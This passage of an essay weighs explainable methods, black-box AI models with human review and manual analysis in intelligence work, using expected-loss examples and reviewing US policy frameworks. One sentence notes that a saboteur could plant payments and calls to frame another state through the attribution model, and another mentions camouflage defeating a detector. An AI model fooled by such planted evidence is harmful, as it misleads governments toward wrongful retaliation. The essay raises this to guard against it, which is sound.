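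The three options in which people read messages all take the same reading time, so their ranking depends only on how many messages each one misses. The invented penalty of 20 hours for a missed message doesn't affect it. The verdict would change if the false-positive rate on the agency's own messages were above about 1.1 per cent, because the keyword search would then miss fewer.

### Spotting troop movements overnight

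An agency receives 3,000 satellite images of military bases in the evening and must report by dawn whether troops have left any of the bases. There is a 10 per cent chance that they have, and if so, only one image shows it. Analysts have time to look at 600 images. If they look at the one that shows a movement, they recognise it 98 per cent of the time. They also have a 2 per cent chance each night of mistaking something harmless for a movement. A miss loses 100 points and a false report loses 10.

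Working by hand, the analysts see a fifth of the images and miss about 80 per cent of movements. An explainable rule could flag every image whose brightness has changed by more than a fixed amount since the day before. Suppose it flags the right image 90 per cent of the time, but also flags half of the others because of shadows and cloud. The analysts can look at only 600 of the 1,500 or so flagged images, so they find 35 per cent of movements. A black-box detector also flags the right image 90 per cent of the time, but with only about 150 false flags. The analysts can look at every image it flags, and they find 88 per cent of movements. If nobody checked its flags, the detector would send out a false report every night.

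The black box with an analyst confirming its detections is clearly the best choice. It would stop being best if the detector's recall fell below about 36 per cent, which might happen if the army had found a camouflage that defeats it. It would also stop being best if the customer wanted to know whether the troops left to attack, because the analyst could not check that answer against the image, and that check is what made the black box safe.

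### A file of sixty reports

An analyst has a week to assess a minister's loyalties from a file of sixty reports, and reading them all takes ten hours. The penalty is 100 points for a miss, 50 for a false finding and 0.1 for each hour of work.

If the analyst reads everything, she has a 3 per cent chance of missing the crucial detail and a 2 per cent chance of making a false finding. A keyword search cuts her reading to 20 reports but raises her chance of missing the detail to 15 per cent. A language model that summarises the file has a 10 per cent chance of missing the detail and a 5 per cent chance of making a false claim. In three hours of checking, she would catch 80 per cent of false claims but only 30 per cent of omissions.

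She should read the file. This agrees with the Turing report's rule, since reading the sixty reports answers the question comprehensively and she can explain every step. A different deadline could change the verdict. If each hour were worth more than 0.5 points, the checked summary would have the lower expected loss, and if the answer were due in three hours, she couldn't read the whole file.

She could also read the file first, then ask the model what she has overlooked and open any report it mentions. If this check took half an hour and caught half of her misses, her expected loss would fall from 5.0 to about 3.6, lower than for any of the four options. The model would add to her reading instead of replacing it, much as Nalisnick and colleagues recommend.

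### Attributing an act of sabotage

An explosion cuts an undersea power cable. A model compares ship movements, payments and intercepted calls, and attributes the attack to a neighbouring state. The government may retaliate. The penalty is 1,000 points for accusing the wrong state, 50 for naming nobody, and 1 for each day of delay.

| Option | Chance of naming the wrong culprit | Chance of naming nobody | Days | Expected loss |
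|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators without AI | 4% | 40% | 14 | 74 |
| Structured comparison of hypotheses | 2% | 35% | 16 | 54 |
| Black box, with reviewers who catch 30% of wrong accusations | 5.6% | 12.4% | 2 | 64 |
| Black box alone | 8% | 10% | 0 | 85 |

Analysts should base the attribution on the structured comparison and use the model only to supply leads for investigators. The structured comparison's advantage is small with the losses assumed here, but it grows quickly if retaliation could start a war. If a wrong accusation counted as a loss of 10,000 points, the expected loss would be about 234 points for the structured comparison and 568 for the reviewed black box.

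The choice depends most on what the government will do with the answer. If it only plans to put more guards on other cables, the penalty for a wrong attribution might be 100 points. The black-box options would then score 13 or 14, compared with 36 for the structured comparison. The two methods score the same when that penalty is about 700 points.

Independent evidence would also change the verdict. Suppose investigators spend ten days looking for evidence the model never processed, such as the ship's log, and this exposes 80 per cent of wrong accusations. The expected loss from using the model then falls to about 34. This supports the British officials who wanted corroboration before acting on an AI finding, although the accusation would by then rest mainly on the log.

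The 8 per cent error rate is suspect, because a saboteur who wants to frame another state can plant payments and radio calls for the model to find.

Retaliation also raises legal and diplomatic problems that the table leaves out. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's collection of policy briefs from an Australian research project, the lawyer Ashley Deeks argues that a state that uses force because of an AI error has probably broken international law, unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable or some other legal excuse applies. A government that couldn't explain why a model accused its neighbour would find it hard to show that its mistake was reasonable. Deeks adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and advises states not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate.

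### Published decision frameworks

The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) tells staff to consider whether a method without AI could achieve the goal at lower risk, whether the likely harms outweigh the benefits, and how false positives and false negatives would affect the mission. It also tells them to prepare for a reader who asks, "How do you know this?" These questions cover most of the inputs to the expected-loss formula, but not how many errors reviewers catch. The framework is, in its own words, "not a checklist" and gives no weights, so two analysts could give the same answers to every question and still make different choices.

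The White House framework of October 2024, which is almost certainly no longer in force, came closer to a decision rule. For high-impact uses, agencies had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and test it in a realistic setting. They could not use it "if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". By default, the framework counted using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence as high-impact. It also barred agencies from sending out analysis based solely on AI without sufficiently warning readers. An agency that wanted to use the black box alone in the sabotage case would have had to meet all these requirements.

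The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the memorandum that replaced this policy, tells agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay" and to choose technology "optimized for their intended use". It doesn't require them to compare AI with other methods, though they still could, and the governance policy that the memorandum ordered might require it.

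Other proposals give more weight to the danger of not adopting AI. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter from an American commission on AI and national security, says that agencies should balance the technical risks of new tools against the "substantial operational risks" of not keeping pace. Corin Stone's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, published by Just Security, sets out a procedure for doing this. An agency estimates how likely and how severe a failure would be, adjusts for precautions, and compares the result with the risk it is willing to accept. It then considers whether not using AI would be even riskier.

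Stone's procedure resembles the expected-loss method, but it uses levels such as low, moderate and high instead of numbers. Levels are easier to agree on and less likely to suggest false precision when evidence is thin, but they also hide important differences. In the opening example, an official might reasonably call both 3.5 and 1.6 per cent "low", although one is more than twice the other. Stone's procedure is also designed for deciding whether an agency should build or buy a system, whereas an analyst with one question and a deadline needs to compare specific methods in minutes.

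### Objections to the sums

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are invented. In real work they would often be guesses too, and an analyst who wanted to use a model could choose guesses that favoured it. Writing the guesses down doesn't make them true, but it lets a colleague challenge them. "I think reviewers would catch far fewer than 30 per cent" is a more useful criticism than "I don't trust the model", because it can be tested.

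Even when the inputs are measured, the result can look more precise than it is. Suppose a black box makes 5 errors in 100 test cases, and reviewers catch 3 of 10 planted errors. The formula again gives 3.5 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence range is about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent for the error rate and 7 to 65 per cent for the share caught. If we combine the extremes, the rate of uncaught errors could be anywhere from 0.6 to 10.5 per cent. The explainable method's 1.6 per cent falls inside that range, so these tests can't show which method is safer. Stone concedes that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement" because they reflect the quality of the data and the subjective views of the people who make them.

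Analysts can reduce this problem by working out where the better choice would change, instead of trusting a single total. It is easier to judge whether a model's error rate is above or below 2.3 per cent than to estimate it exactly. In the message case, the checked model is the better choice across such a wide range of estimates that rough guesses are enough. In the sabotage case, small changes in the estimates reverse the result, so an analyst shouldn't cite the totals to justify her choice. She should look for more evidence or choose the option whose errors are easier to reverse.

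The objection about comparing losses is harder to answer. Lives lost in a mistaken retaliation and hours of an analyst's time have no natural common unit. Averaging also makes a small chance of catastrophe look equivalent to a large chance of a nuisance, and a government may reasonably refuse to run a 2 per cent risk of an unjust war, whatever the benefit. It can do this by setting a limit on that risk before anyone adds up the losses.

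Any choice of method implies a comparison of harms, even if the person choosing refuses to make one. In the sabotage case, choosing the reviewed black box over the structured comparison implies that accusing the wrong state is less than about 14 times as bad as naming nobody. A minister who would reject that ratio has a reason to reject the method, even if she distrusts every other number in the table. The analyst should ask the minister for the ratio rather than supply it, because deciding how much the country should fear a wrongful attack is a political judgement.
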